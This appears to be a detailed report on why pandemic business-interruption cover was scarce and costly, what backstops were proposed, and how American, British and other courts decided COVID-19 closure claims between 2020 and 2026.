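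Pandemic cover is expensive even when its seller knows the odds. Schanz and colleagues include a calculation by Lutz Wilhelmy of the reinsurer Swiss Re, who assumed one pandemic every 33 years and a total loss on every policy when it came. The yearly price, as a share of the cover, has three parts:

| Part of the price | Share of the cover |
|---|---|
| Expected claims | 3% |
| Taxes, regulation and other costs of holding capital | about 2% |
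| Extra return for investors | about 7% |
| Total, before administration | about 12% |

Investors demand the extra return because they would lose money on the insurance just as a pandemic drove down their other investments. Wilhelmy estimated this extra return from corporate bonds, which also tend to default in recessions. A hotel that wanted $1 million of cover would pay $120,000 a year, four times its expected annual loss of $30,000.

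Supply was limited too, though few people had reason to notice before 2020. Peter Lacovara, who ran the Marsh practice that sold PathogenRX, told Insurance Journal that Munich Re could write only so much before the product took up its whole balance sheet. By April 2020 risk managers were calling him every day, but new policies excluded COVID-19, and covering the next pandemic would have required more capital from other insurers and investors. The lack of buyers before the pandemic was related to the lack of capacity once it began, because the high price that put buyers off was mostly the cost of scarce capital.

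### Closure losses and insurers' capital

According to *All (Mostly) Quiet on the Business Interruption Front* (West, 2022), the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, estimated in mid-2020 that insurers would owe around $400 billion a month if every American business won cover for its closure losses. That would exhaust the capital of American property and casualty insurers within months. Schanz and colleagues put the capital of all the world's non-life insurers at about $2 trillion, enough to cover five months of losses at that rate.

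The industry used this estimate to argue against making insurers pay, but it assumed that every business would collect. Many businesses had no business-interruption cover, and the policies that included it had limits. Schanz and colleagues report that such cover makes up less than 2% of the global property and casualty market. A law that forced insurers to honour only the policies they had sold would have cost far less than $400 billion a month.

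The figure also looks high as a measure of what businesses lost. *Insurability of pandemic risks* (Gründl et al., 2021) reports that American GDP fell by $1.73 trillion between the first and second quarters of 2020. American national accounts normally state quarterly output at an annual rate, so the drop works out at about $145 billion a month. The comparison is rough because growth at some firms offset losses at others, and some closures had already lowered first-quarter GDP.

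Even so, insurers could not have promised to cover all the losses. At $145 billion a month, a year of losses would total about $1.7 trillion. That is most of the capital of the world's non-life insurers, which also has to back car, home and liability policies. The industry's figure probably exaggerated how quickly universal cover would have bankrupted insurers, but the conclusion holds even if monthly losses were much lower.

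### Bills to impose cover retroactively

Some legislators wanted insurers to pay whatever their policies said. In New Jersey, a proposal would have made them cover closure losses at small and medium-sized businesses, but the legislature suspended it in late March 2020, according to *How to Understand the Role of Insurance Mechanism in a Global Pandemic?*

California's bill, AB 1552, was narrower. According to Crowell & Moring's *Insurers' COVID-19 Notepad* (2020), it would have required courts to presume that the virus was present on a closed business's premises and had physically damaged them, unless the insurer could show otherwise. Policyholders would therefore not have had to prove physical damage, which was their main difficulty in court. But the bill left virus exclusions in force, so a restaurant whose policy included the 2006 form would probably still have lost.

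According to West, the insurance lobby and the courts ended most of the concern about retroactive cover. Lobbyists could point to the solvency figures, and most American judges were dismissing the claims under the policies as written. The bills also faced the US Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts, although courts allow some exceptions. By April 2022 West knew of only one state, Washington, where legislators were still trying.

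Retroactive cover is costly even if insurers stay solvent. Insurers set premiums and buy reinsurance based on the wording of their policies. If a legislature can add a covered cause after a loss, insurers have to hold capital even for causes they excluded, and their reinsurers may not pay a share of the claims. But without such a law, business owners who had never noticed the exclusion bore the loss themselves.

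### Can private insurers cover a pandemic?

In October 2020 the Geneva Association concluded that private insurers can cover most deaths and illness in a pandemic but not business interruption from nationwide lockdowns, according to PreventionWeb's *An investigation into the insurability of pandemic risk*. The association's members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers, which would have to supply the cover if the association had judged these losses insurable. Its 2021 report argues that lockdown losses fail two of Berliner's criteria for insurability. They are neither random nor independent, because governments choose to impose lockdowns on many firms at once, and the largest possible loss could bankrupt the industry.

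The economists Robert Hartwig, Greg Niehaus and Joseph Qiu calculated how much capital a pool would need to have a 99% chance of paying all its claims. Schanz and colleagues reproduce their results, which ignore administrative costs:

| Losses in the pool | Capital per $100 of expected losses |
|---|---|
| Independent, with known severity | $55 |
| Independent, with uncertain severity | $170 |
| Correlated within 20 separate groups, like natural catastrophes | $220 |
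| Severity correlated across all policyholders | $750 |
| Frequency and severity both correlated | $950 |

The difference between the third and last rows explains why insurers sell hurricane cover but avoid pandemic cover. Hurricanes, like pandemics, cause losses for many policyholders at once, but only in some regions.

Gründl and colleagues estimated the price of a hypothetical contract that would pay $2,000 a month for a year to people who lost their jobs at small businesses in a pandemic. They modelled losses from COVID-19 data and priced them using the relationship between price and extreme losses in American natural-catastrophe insurance. They estimated that an insurer with 1% to 3% of the market would have to charge roughly 4.5 to 5 times the expected loss, a markup in about the top fifth of those in the catastrophe market. They call this a lower bound because it leaves out the link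 between pandemic claims and losses on other kinds of insurance.

Their estimate of the loss is hard to believe. They put the average loss in the worst 1% of years at $4.6 trillion. At $24,000 a person, that would mean about 190 million claims, more than the number of people in the American workforce. The error matters less for the price, since in their model cutting the loss to a quarter of that size would lower the markup by only about a fifth. Wilhelmy used a different method and reached a price of four times the expected loss.

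Some firms would still buy at such prices, so the economists' results describe a market that is very small but possible. Several proposals aim to enlarge it.

A pandemic hits everyone in the same year, but most years have no pandemic, so a fund could spread the losses over time. It would collect premiums in years without a pandemic and borrow if one came before it had saved enough. In the pool of 10,000 policies described at the start, the $2 billion event costs an average of $20 million a year. If the event came in the tenth year, a fund that had saved $20 million a year would hold $200 million, before interest, and would need to borrow $1.8 billion. A private insurer would struggle to borrow that much in a crisis, and its customers could leave before they had repaid the debt. A government can borrow more easily and repay through taxes.

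Gründl and colleagues modelled a 50-year scheme that all participating insurers would have to join. It halved their measure of extreme losses, but the markup for an insurer with 1% of the market fell only from 4.4 to 4.0. They describe this as the best case, because insurers might enter or leave the market after a pandemic and politicians might interfere with the fund. Governments might also keep businesses closed for longer if insurers were paying.

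*The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance in insuring pandemics* raises the related idea of insurers collecting premiums after the loss. However, many policyholders would receive the bill just after a pandemic had closed their businesses.

An insurer can carry even a highly correlated risk if it sells little enough cover. In February 2020, insurers in the Chinese province of Hainan began to cover lost production, wages and quarantine costs from COVID-19. The policies lasted six months and paid at most about $300,000 per company. Twelve insurers shared the risk, and the government subsidised the buyers. Schanz and colleagues report that the product spread to most of China. This example shows that insurers will cover lockdowns within tight limits and with public money, though $300,000 would cover little of a large hotel's losses.

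Munich Re has also continued to sell pandemic cover. Insurance Journal reported in February 2026 that Munich Re's Lloyd's syndicate had formed a consortium with other Lloyd's insurers. Its parametric policies use three triggers: the World Health Organization (WHO) reports an outbreak, the WHO declares an emergency, and the authorities impose restrictions in the area covered. Private cover is therefore available, but as a specialist product that firms have to seek out.

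*Insuring the Uninsurable* (2022) argues that catastrophe bonds could carry part of the risk of pandemics and so reduce the cost to taxpayers. The world's bond and share markets were worth more than $175 trillion before the pandemic, many times insurers' capital. Investors have taken on some pandemic risk since 2003, when Swiss Re raised $400 million of protection against a surge in deaths. But they like hurricane bonds mainly because hurricanes do not usually move the stock market. They would want a much higher return for covering a pandemic that closes businesses, because share prices would move too. Schanz and colleagues expect investors' demand for pandemic risk to stay very small. They also mention a suggestion by the economists Louaas and Picard to build cover from financial positions that gain when some industries suffer and others prosper.

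### Who would have paid under the proposed backstops

*Framework for Evaluating the Role of Insurance in Managing Risk of Future Pandemics* (2023) separates plans in which insurers only sell policies and handle claims for a fee from those in which they also risk their own capital. The American proposals of 2020 included both. Schanz and colleagues give the terms:

| Proposal | Insurers would pay | Government would pay | Would businesses have to buy? |
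|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Risk Insurance Act | A deductible of 5% of premium, then 5% of further losses | 95% above the deductible, up to $750 billion a year | No |
| Business Continuity Protection Program | Nothing | Up to 80% of payroll and other operating expenses for three months | No |
| Chubb's plan, small businesses | $15 billion of the first $250 billion, rising to $30 billion over 20 years | The rest of the first $250 billion and all of the next $500 billion | No, but those that opted out would lose federal pandemic aid |
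| Chubb's plan, larger businesses | No more than $15 billion at first, rising later | The share of the risk that insurers passed on | No |
| Britain's Pandemic Re | Claims up to the capacity of a shared reinsurance pool | A guarantee behind the pool | No |

The Pandemic Risk Insurance Act copied the structure of the terrorism programme but would have left insurers with a much smaller share of losses. The insurer in the earlier example, with $1 billion of premium and $700 million of losses, would have paid $82.5 million under this bill, compared with $300 million under the current terrorism terms. Participation would have been voluntary, but insurers that took part would have had to offer pandemic cover.

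Three insurance trade groups proposed the Business Continuity Protection Program, under which businesses would buy protection in advance and the government would pay them a set amount once it declared a health emergency. Insurers would have carried no risk. Chubb, a large insurer, instead proposed that insurers put up some of their own capital. Its small-business scheme could have paid out up to $750 billion, of which insurers would have covered 2%. Small firms would have paid premiums only for the insurers' share, and taxpayers would have covered the rest without charge.

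Supporters of involving insurers argue that they are useful even when the government pays nearly all the claims, because they already have the customers and know how to settle claims. Insurers that risk their own money also have a reason to charge careful firms less, and they might take on more of the risk as they learn to price it. Insurers' share of terrorism losses did rise in this way, but Schanz and colleagues doubt that private capital could ever cover the highest layers of pandemic losses.

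### Why no backstop passed

Disagreement within the industry made a backstop harder to pass. The trade groups wanted insurers to bear none of the losses, while Chubb wanted them to bear a small share. Marsh, a broker that stood to earn commission on the new policies, lobbied for a partnership between government and insurers and was still making that case to the Senate in July 2021 (South, 2021).

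A second difficulty was whether to make cover compulsory. If firms can decline it, most may go uninsured. Schanz and colleagues put take-up of voluntary terrorism cover in the United States at about 60%, and of home earthquake insurance in California at about 10%. Compulsory cover would reach everyone, but it amounts to a new tax on businesses. In France, insurers offered €2 billion of capacity for a scheme based on mandatory purchase, but talks had stalled by January 2021 because the government would not support it.

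Many governments also postponed the decision on a backstop until they understood the pandemic better. By then they had paid for much of the damage, and the pressure to act had eased. That pressure had never been as strong as after September 2001, because most property policies already excluded viruses. Insurers could go on selling those policies without a backstop, and their customers could keep their mortgages without pandemic cover.

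In Britain, missing insurance did stop business. Film producers could not restart work after insurers withdrew cover for COVID-19, so the government launched a £500 million scheme in July 2020. It would pay up to £5 million per production for a fee of 1% of the budget. The government also agreed to reinsure trade credit insurance, which protects suppliers whose customers fail to pay, with a guarantee of up to £10 billion. It received 90% of premiums and paid 90% of claims until losses reached £3 billion, and paid all claims above that. Both schemes were temporary, and ministers could set them up without new legislation.

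### Relief after the event and the demand for insurance

Most other businesses got help through grants, loans and wage subsidies. Germany extended payments to workers on reduced hours under a scheme that dated from the 1960s. In the United States, the Paycheck Protection Program lent about $800 billion to small businesses, which had paid no premium for the support, and later forgave most of it. The total was slightly more than the annual cap in the proposed Pandemic Risk Insurance Act.

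Relief of this kind can reach firms that would never have bought insurance, and a government can adapt it to a disaster nobody foresaw. But officials have to design it in a hurry, and no agreement ties the payments to each firm's losses. The relief also gives firms less reason to prepare for the next pandemic.

Economists call it charity hazard when people decline to insure because they expect the state to help. Suppose a hotel can buy $1 million of cover for $120,000 a year. If it expects $600,000 in relief after a pandemic, which it would get only if uninsured, the policy adds just $400,000 to the relief it would otherwise receive. If a pandemic happens every 33 years on average, that extra $400,000 is worth about $12,000 a year, a tenth of the premium.

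Charity hazard probably explains little of the lack of interest in PathogenRX in 2018, when few firms had imagined a national lockdown or the government relief that would follow. It is a larger obstacle to selling pandemic cover now. Chubb's plan tried to remove it by denying federal aid to small firms that opted out. This would work only if their owners believed that a future government would refuse to help closed restaurants and their staff, even though the government had helped them in 2020.

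## 2020–2026: The American lawsuits over COVID-19 closures

American businesses had no backstop and no law that imposed cover after the fact, so they had to show that their existing policies covered their closure losses. They filed almost 2,400 lawsuits. Insurers won about nine in ten of the early rulings, usually because judges found that a closure order did not physically harm property. The virus exclusions of 2006 were often only a second defence, though in North Carolina an exclusion decided the outcome.

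### The suits and the early rulings

The main record of these suits is the Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker (2020), a database that law professor Tom Baker runs at the University of Pennsylvania. It listed more than 1,400 suits by December 2020 and about 2,122 a year later. Frost's *Insurers not out of the woods on COVID BI "brushfires"* gives a 2022 total of 2,328. The newest total, almost 2,400, appears in *Who's on the Hook for Pandemic-Related Business Disruptions* (2023), a Corporate Compliance Insights article by a law firm that represents insurers. This total is probably close to final, because most property policies allow only one or two years to sue.

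Restaurants and other food businesses had brought 751 of the 2,328 suits, outpatient health services 253, and hotels and other lodging 153. Policyholders most often sued Hartford (294 suits), Zurich (232) and Cincinnati Financial (188). According to *Virus exclusions* (Baker 2021), a series of posts on the tracker's website, Cincinnati normally sold policies without a virus exclusion, so it had to win on other wording.

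Insurers usually began with a motion to dismiss. This asks the judge to end a suit before either side produces evidence, on the ground that the policy would not pay even if everything the policyholder alleges is true. Counts based on the tracker show how often insurers won:

| Rulings counted | Federal courts | State courts |
|---|---|---|
| All rulings on the merits, to July 7, 2021 | 91.6% of 370 | 68.4% of 114 |
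| Motions to dismiss, to December 2021 | over 95% of 570 | over 76% of 176 |
| Motions to dismiss, to February 2022 | over 95% of 598 | over 78% of 194 |

The 2021 merits figures come from *Reinfection*, a conference presentation by Shugrue, Stempel and colleagues (2021), who describe their data as incomplete. The later figures come from JD Supra's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage Litigation* and Claims Journal (2022). The law firm SDV (2022) separately counted more than 600 decisions and also found that insurers won over 90% of the time.

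Insurers did well at later stages too. By the end of February 2022 they had won about 52 summary judgments (rulings a judge makes on undisputed facts without a trial), and policyholders had won 11. A New Orleans judge ruled for underwriters at Lloyd's in February 2021 after a three-day trial. That October, a federal jury in Missouri found for Cincinnati against a Kansas City restaurant and bar operator in the first jury trial, Crowell & Moring reported. Insurers also won the first 28 decisions by federal appeals courts.

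### Why these shares are not the odds on a claim

These figures describe rulings, and many disputes ended without one, so a restaurant owner in 2020 could not have read them as a 5% or 24% chance of payment. *State courts not jumping on the federal bandwagon* (Hauser, 2021), another page of posts from the tracker's team, includes a count from February 2021. By then, policyholders had dropped 197 suits, while judges had dismissed only 113 on the merits. In another 216 suits, an insurer had answered the complaint without asking the court to dismiss it. Presumably some of the policyholders who dropped their suits had given up and others had settled, but the count does not separate them.

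The policyholders who sued were also not typical. William Stewart, a lawyer for insurers, told Frost that most of the cases he saw sought at least several hundred thousand dollars, and that the cost of suing with little chance of winning deterred many small claims. A café that lost $40,000 would rarely have found it worthwhile to sue alone. It might have joined a class action, and about 469 of the 2,122 suits in the December 2021 count sought class status. But *Forum Shopping COVID-19 Business Interruption Insurance Claims* reports that federal class actions against insurers have historically succeeded only about a quarter of the time. *Recent Policyholder Victories in US Coronavirus Insurance Coverage Litigation* (2021), by Covington, a firm that represents policyholders, adds that many of the first suits came from small and mid-sized businesses whose policies had the standard virus exclusion.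 Early losses therefore included many of the weakest claims.

The results for policyholders can also look better than they were, because defeating a motion to dismiss only allows a case to continue. K&L Gates' *COVID-19 Insurance Coverage Developments* (2021) notes that many early rulings for policyholders only called for more evidence. The state figures are less reliable than the federal ones, because Baker's team had no good way to find every state case.

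Moreover, the rulings were not independent. Hauser describes a Texas federal judge who, while an appeal was pending, took his view of the main questions directly from earlier COVID-19 rulings in the region. Hundreds of judges were interpreting nearly the same phrase, and many were reading each other's opinions, so the 570 rulings should not be counted as 570 separate tests of the wording. The legal risk to insurers was also correlated. A state's highest court has the last word on how to read a contract under that state's law, so one decision could change the result for every similar policy in the state.

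### Is losing the use of a restaurant a "direct physical loss"?

The policies were mostly "all-risk" policies, which cover every cause of loss they do not exclude. But they cover only physical loss or damage. The Supreme Court of North Carolina's *N. State Deli, LLC v. Cincinnati Ins. Co.* (2024) illustrates this with an alien spaceship. If the spaceship crashes into a restaurant, the insurer must pay, because the building is damaged and the policy doesn't exclude aliens. If it only dumps glitter on the restaurant, the insurer could probably refuse, because the owner can vacuum it up.

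The restaurants in that case had bought business-income cover from Cincinnati. The cover paid for income lost when direct "loss" to property caused a suspension of business. The policy defined "loss" as "accidental physical loss or accidental physical damage" but did not define either of those phrases.

The restaurants argued that "loss" must mean something other than "damage", or the policy would not need both words. In ordinary English, they said, a person can lose a thing by being deprived of it, and the closure orders deprived owners of their dining rooms. They argued that the orders also had a physical effect, by controlling who could enter the premises and what could happen there. They added that because the policy covered business income, a buyer would reasonably expect it to protect the premises' ability to earn money.

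Cincinnati answered that losing the use of property is different from losing the property, and that the orders regulated people's activities but left the buildings unchanged. "Loss" still differs from "damage" on this reading because it covers theft and total destruction. Cincinnati also pointed to the "period of restoration", the time for which the policy pays, because a dining room closed by the governor needs no repair. That period ends when the property should be repaired, rebuilt or replaced, when the business reopens at a new permanent location, or after twelve months, whichever comes first.

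The word "or" helps the restaurants less than they claimed, because "loss" can mean theft, which is already different from "damage". The restoration clause is stronger evidence for Cincinnati, since its first two end points both assume that something has happened to the building. The court replied that the twelve-month limit would apply if neither of those did. This makes the restaurants' reading workable but not more natural than Cincinnati's.

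The restaurants' interpretation only had to be reasonable, because under North Carolina law ambiguous terms in an insurance policy are read against the insurer, which chose the words. The court found both sides' interpretations reasonable. It also considered that Cincinnati's policy had no virus exclusion. In data that state regulators collected in June 2020, 82.83% of business policies had one. One owner said he had asked his broker for virus cover because of an earlier norovirus outbreak, and that the broker had indicated he was covered. The trial court ruled for the restaurants in October 2020, an appeals court reversed the ruling, and the state's highest court restored it in December 2024.

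Other policyholders argued that the virus itself, rather than the closure orders, had physically altered their premises by sticking to tables and hanging in the air. A Pennsylvania trial judge accepted this theory in a July 2021 opinion on a gym's claim, drawing on older cases in which contamination had made a building unusable. The usual answer was that cleaning removes the virus and leaves the building unharmed. In about 60% of the cases that Shugrue and colleagues analysed, judges required something like a permanent structural change, and insurers won nearly all of those. Policyholders who alleged that the virus was present did only slightly better than those who did not, and the difference was not statistically significant.

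### The state supreme courts

Most of the early rulings came from federal judges, who had to predict how each state's highest court would read the contract. For a time it seemed they might have guessed wrong. *The Biggest COVID-19 Business Interruption Rulings Of 2022* (Zigterman, 2023) reports that policyholders won that year at the Vermont Supreme Court and in intermediate appeals courts in Louisiana, Pennsylvania and California.

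The Louisiana case was the country's first COVID-19 coverage suit. Cajun Conti, which owned the Oceana Grill restaurant in New Orleans, lost at trial in 2021, won on appeal in July 2022, and lost at the state's supreme court in March 2023. In 2024, the highest courts of Pennsylvania and California also sided with insurers. United Policyholders' *Business Insurance Battle for Covid Losses Shifts to State High Courts* cites the tracker's count, in which insurers won nine of the first ten state high court decisions. Morrison Mahoney's *2023 The Year in Review* lists further wins for insurers in states including Connecticut, Nevada and New Hampshire.

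The North Carolina opinion collects definitions of "direct physical loss" from six of these courts, which are paraphrased here:

| State | What counts as direct physical loss | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont (2022) | Lasting destruction or deprivation, in whole or in part, linked to a physical event or condition | Policyholder |
| Connecticut (2023) | A tangible alteration or deprivation that makes the property physically unusable or inaccessible | Insurer |
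| Louisiana (2023) | A tangible loss or damage, or the property becoming uninhabitable | Insurer |
| Nevada (2023) | Tangible destruction or dispossession, from a tangible impact on the property itself | Insurer |
| California (2024) | Injury to or impairment of the property as property | Insurer |
| Pennsylvania (2024) | Disappearance, deterioration, or the absence of a physical capability or function | Insurer |

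North Carolina's judges treated this variety of definitions as evidence that the phrase is ambiguous, and declined to add their own. But courts can define a term differently and still agree about a particular case. Five of the six courts agreed that the phrase did not cover the COVID-19 claims before them.

Legal commentators disagree about how many state high courts have sided with policyholders. PSRB's *North Carolina Supreme Court Rules Covid Creates Direct Physical Loss* (2024) calls North Carolina's the only one to find that COVID-19 caused direct physical loss, while McGuireWoods' *North Carolina Supreme Court Unlocks the Door to COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage* (2024) also counts Vermont's. The Vermont court let a shipbuilder's suit continue based on its allegations, without deciding whether the insurer had to pay. On either count, policyholders had very little success in state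 high courts.

### Did virus exclusions bar the claims?

Virus exclusions worked well when they used the word "virus" and covered indirect causes. Policyholders argued that the government order, not the virus, had caused the loss. Judges rarely accepted this, because without the virus there would have been no order. Crowell & Moring quotes a Tennessee federal judge who found that the coronavirus had "inescapably" caused a physiotherapy clinic's loss, directly or indirectly. In preliminary figures from Shugrue and colleagues, the argument succeeded in fewer than 5% of the decisions where they could trace it.

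Policyholders had more success challenging an exclusion's wording when the insurer had departed from the standard text. In September 2020 a Florida federal court found Hartford's exclusion ambiguous because it was part of a clause about fungi, bacteria and viruses that could be read as applying only to defective materials. A month later a California judge enforced another insurer's exclusion, which applied to any actual, alleged or threatened presence of a disease-causing organism. He said his ruling might not extend to narrower exclusions.

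A New Hampshire hotel group, Schleicher and Stebbins, had policies from several insurers. Most of the policies excluded "microorganisms" and defined the term without mentioning viruses. In 2021 a trial judge ruled that this exclusion did not apply to COVID-19 and ordered those insurers to provide cover. Only Axis, whose exclusion contained the word "virus", did not have to. Two years later the state's supreme court ruled for the insurers on the question of physical loss, so the hotels lost even though they had won on the exclusion.

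Some policies excluded viruses indirectly, by excluding "contamination" and defining it to include viruses. Baker's team called this a hidden virus exclusion. On the day it ruled for the restaurants, North Carolina's highest court used a contamination exclusion to reject a claim by Cato, a clothing chain, against Zurich. A federal appeals court enforced another such exclusion in November 2025, according to Mealey's (2025), a legal news service.

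Policyholders could also challenge the exclusion by pointing to how it was approved. Under the doctrine of regulatory estoppel, a court may stop insurers from relying on a clause if they misled regulators to get it approved. In 2006 ISO had told regulators that property policies had not paid out for losses from viruses. If the policies did cover some of these losses, ISO had presented a cut in cover as a clarification, and customers had lost that cover without getting a lower premium.

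This argument works only if ISO's statement was false, and every ruling that a virus causes no physical loss makes the statement look true. The argument is most plausible in a state like North Carolina, where the highest court reads physical loss broadly. Elsewhere, a policyholder who defeated the exclusion this way would still have to prove physical loss. The courts also paid little attention to the history. Shugrue and colleagues found that only 18% of decisions cited any outside source on what the policy meant, such as the drafting history of the virus exclusion. Insurers rarely raised this history themselves. It suggested that insurers with the exclusion had never meant to cover a pandemic, but it weakened the position of insurers without one.

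### Which wording decided the cases

In the first months, rulings seemed to depend on whether the policy had a virus exclusion. By October 29, 2020, Baker had counted 45 rulings on motions to dismiss. Insurers had won 24 of the 29 (83%) where the policy had the exclusion and 7 of the 16 (44%) where it did not.

That gap must have narrowed in the federal courts, where insurers lost only 31 of the 370 rulings to July 2021. If policies without a virus exclusion made up the same share of these rulings as in October 2020, they accounted for about 130, and insurers won about three-quarters of those even if all 31 losses were among them. The mix of cases may have changed, but at least five policyholders without a virus exclusion also lost federal appeals in 2021: two dental practices, a hotel, a manufacturer and a company called TJBC. The law professors Erik Knutsen and Jeffrey Stempel, quoted by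 Above the Law in a sponsored article, concluded that insurers were winning on the question of physical damage, not on the 2006 exclusion.

A policyholder had to get past both pieces of wording, while an insurer needed only one of them:

| | Court finds no physical loss | Court finds physical loss |
|---|---|---|
| **No virus exclusion** | Insurer wins (Oral Surgeons, federal appeals court, 2021) | Policyholder wins (North State Deli, North Carolina, 2024) |
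| **Virus exclusion** | Insurer wins on both grounds (Nail Nook, Ohio, 2021) | Insurer wins on the exclusion (Cato, North Carolina, 2024) |

So judges mostly ruled for insurers on grounds other than the exclusions, and in most states insurers would have won without them. But the exclusions helped insurers more than the number of rulings decided on them suggests, for two reasons.

A virus exclusion also made it harder to argue that the property had suffered physical loss. The best way to show physical harm was to allege that the virus had contaminated the premises, but as Baker points out, a policyholder with an exclusion had reason to avoid saying so, because the exclusion would then apply. An owner who instead blamed the governor's order could not point to anything that had physically happened to the building. The exclusion also seems to have discouraged owners from continuing their suits.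 Baker's team followed 30 suits that judges had dismissed while allowing the policyholder to file a new complaint. Nine of the 11 policyholders without an exclusion did so, but only 5 of the 19 with one did.

Virus exclusions also protected insurers in case courts read "physical loss" broadly, which nobody could rule out in 2020. Even if every state had followed North Carolina, an exclusion like the one in Cato's policy would still have defeated the claim. According to regulators, only about 17% of business policies lacked a virus exclusion, so a nationwide defeat would have been limited to a minority of customers. However, some exclusions had faulty wording, and the 17% is a share of policies, not of the money at stake.

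A business that claimed under a property policy after its shared AI model failed would also face the physical-loss requirement, because a model's wrong answer doesn't damage a building. Professional liability policies have no such requirement, so an insurer that wanted to avoid AI losses under them would have to rely on an exclusion. The exact wording of that exclusion would matter much more than the wording of exclusions did for most restaurants that sued over COVID-19 closures.

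### Suits still open in 2026

The law firm Hinshaw reports in *2025 Key Insurance Decisions, Trends and Developments* that COVID-19 business-interruption claims have waned. LexisNexis notes in *Advanced Analytical Insights Into a Changing World of Insurance Coverage Disputes* that the time limits for claims over closures have passed. Some older suits continue, and several depend on North State Deli.

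Four businesses in Durham, North Carolina, have gained most from that decision. Their insurer refused their claims again after the state court's ruling. Mediation failed in September 2026, and a federal judge then found the insurer liable for breach of contract and for unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to Mealey's *Judge Rules For Durham, N.C. Restaurants As To Liability* (2026). The insurer had not identified anything in the policies or the facts that distinguished the case from North State Deli.

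Businesses that lost before December 2024 have not been able to use the decision. In July 2026 the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina refused to reopen two finished cases (Mealey's, 2026). *Despite 2024 Ruling, Appeals Court Won't Budge in Golden Corral COVID Case* (Rabb, 2026) describes the same result for the Golden Corral restaurant chain. Whether a business in the state collected could therefore depend on how quickly its case moved through the courts.

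Elsewhere the results are mixed. A Hawaii appeals court revived a restaurant and bar owner's suit in November 2025, finding that the owner had raised a real factual dispute about physical loss. Five weeks earlier, Washington State University lost its case because Washington's highest court had already ruled that a pandemic shutdown is not a physical loss. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to hear insurers' challenge to a tribal court's jurisdiction over a claim for tribal properties.

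Stewart predicted in 2022 that the last disputes would mostly involve large companies with special terms in their policies. One such term is affirmative cover for communicable disease, which Baker's team considered the most favourable wording a policyholder could have. Major League Baseball and its 30 clubs relied partly on such cover when they sued in 2020 over billions of dollars in losses. Their insurance programme had a limit of about $1.64 billion per occurrence. But this cover has conditions. Law360's *Insurer Beats Auto Parts Co.'s $50M COVID-19 Coverage Bid* reports that a North Carolina federal court dismissed a manufacturer's claim because the company had not shown that the actual presence of a disease had limited access to any of its sites.

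Settlements are harder to trace because the parties seldom publish the terms. In November 2025, for example, the parties to a Nevada suit agreed to permanently drop all claims against one insurer. The insurer may have paid, but the notice of the agreement gives no amount. The public record therefore understates what insurers paid by an unknown sum.

### Contract wording and the ability to pay

The judges in these cases were interpreting contracts and did not have to decide whether the industry had enough money to pay. Because insurers won so often, the lawsuits never tested that in practice either. Even if insurers had repeatedly lost on physical loss, the test would have been limited, because most policies also had a virus exclusion. For claims to reach the industry's figure of $400 billion a month, courts or legislatures would have had to set aside both the physical-loss requirement and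 the virus exclusion.

Some courts did express concern about insurers' funds. In an Ohio restaurant case, a federal appeals court warned that stretching a policy to cover something "no one paid for" could leave too little money for the losses that customers had paid to insure. An Ohio state court repeated the passage when it rejected Nail Nook's claim. This was a reason for keeping to the contract, and it would apply equally to solvent and struggling insurers.

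## 2020–2026: British and Australian rulings, and what happened when insurers had to pay

Many British policies covered income lost because of a notifiable disease (one that doctors must report to the authorities) or an official closure, without requiring physical damage. The lack of physical damage, which defeated most American claims, was therefore rarely an issue. British insurers argued instead that illness elsewhere, rather than illness near the insured business, had caused it to close. They lost that argument in the Supreme Court in January 2021, and by March 2023 they had paid small businesses about £1.7 billion. They went on to argue with larger policyholders about how many policy limits they owed, and with their reinsurers about who should bear the cost.

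### One test case for 370,000 policyholders

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, sued on policyholders' behalf in June 2020. It used a court scheme for test cases on questions important to financial markets, which doesn't require a dispute between particular parties. Eight insurers agreed to take part, and the two sides gave the High Court 21 sample policy wordings and a set of agreed facts. The appeals went straight to the Supreme Court. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the outcome could affect some 700 types of policy, more than 60 insurers and 370,000 policyholders. British businesses had an answer to the main questions within about seven months, while a few American suits are still open after six years.

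Four kinds of clause were in dispute:

| Clause | What it did | What the Supreme Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Covered losses from a notifiable disease within a set distance of the premises, typically 25 miles | Each person's illness is a separate occurrence, and only illness inside the radius counts |
| Prevention of access | Covered losses when a public authority stopped access to the premises or their use | A clear, mandatory instruction can be enough without the force of law, and so can the closure of a distinct part of the business |
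| Hybrid | Covered losses when disease led to restrictions that made the premises unusable | Similar tests apply, and every element must occur in the required order |
| Trends | Set the method for estimating what the business would otherwise have earned | Insurers cannot lower that estimate because of other effects of the pandemic |

A restaurant that could still sell takeaway meals might therefore claim for its closed dining room.

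The majority ruled that the disease clauses covered only illness within 25 miles. This at first seemed to help insurers, because the government had closed pubs in response to illness across the whole country, so the insured illness might have caused none of the loss. Two of the five judges, Lord Briggs and Lord Hodge, would have avoided this problem by reading the clause to cover the whole outbreak once a single case had occurred within the radius. The majority's narrower reading meant they had to decide what counts as a cause.

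### Why the "but for" test failed

Lawyers usually test for a cause by asking whether the result would have happened but for that cause. The insurers applied this test to the area around each policyholder, arguing that the government would have closed a given pub even if there had been no infections within 25 miles of it. The judges agreed that it probably would have. Although a circle of that radius covers nearly 2,000 square miles, ministers were reacting to national figures and were unlikely to exempt one healthy district.

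However, about 20 such circles cover almost all of England, and the insurers could make the same argument about each one. It would then follow that no single circle's infections caused the closures, even though the infections in all the circles together plainly did.

The judges illustrated this with an example adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff, though 13 or 14 would have been enough. None of them could have moved it alone, but it would still have gone over if any one of them had not pushed, so under a strict "but for" test none of them caused its destruction. The same problem arises whenever an outcome has more contributors than it needs, because each can argue that it would have happened without them.

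The court concluded that every case of COVID-19 before a government measure was an equally effective cause of that measure. A policyholder with a disease clause only had to show that at least one person inside the radius had been ill by then.

QBE, one of the insurers, had a more careful fallback. Its lawyer proposed comparing the combined effect of all the infections inside the radius with that of all the infections outside it, which would nearly always be far greater. The judges accepted that the policy could be read this way, but thought the reading made no commercial sense. No policy specified what share of the infections had to be local. A pub's cover would also have depended on how many people fell ill in distant towns. And since nobody could divide the effect of a lockdown among individual infections, the insurer had to owe either the whole loss or none of it.

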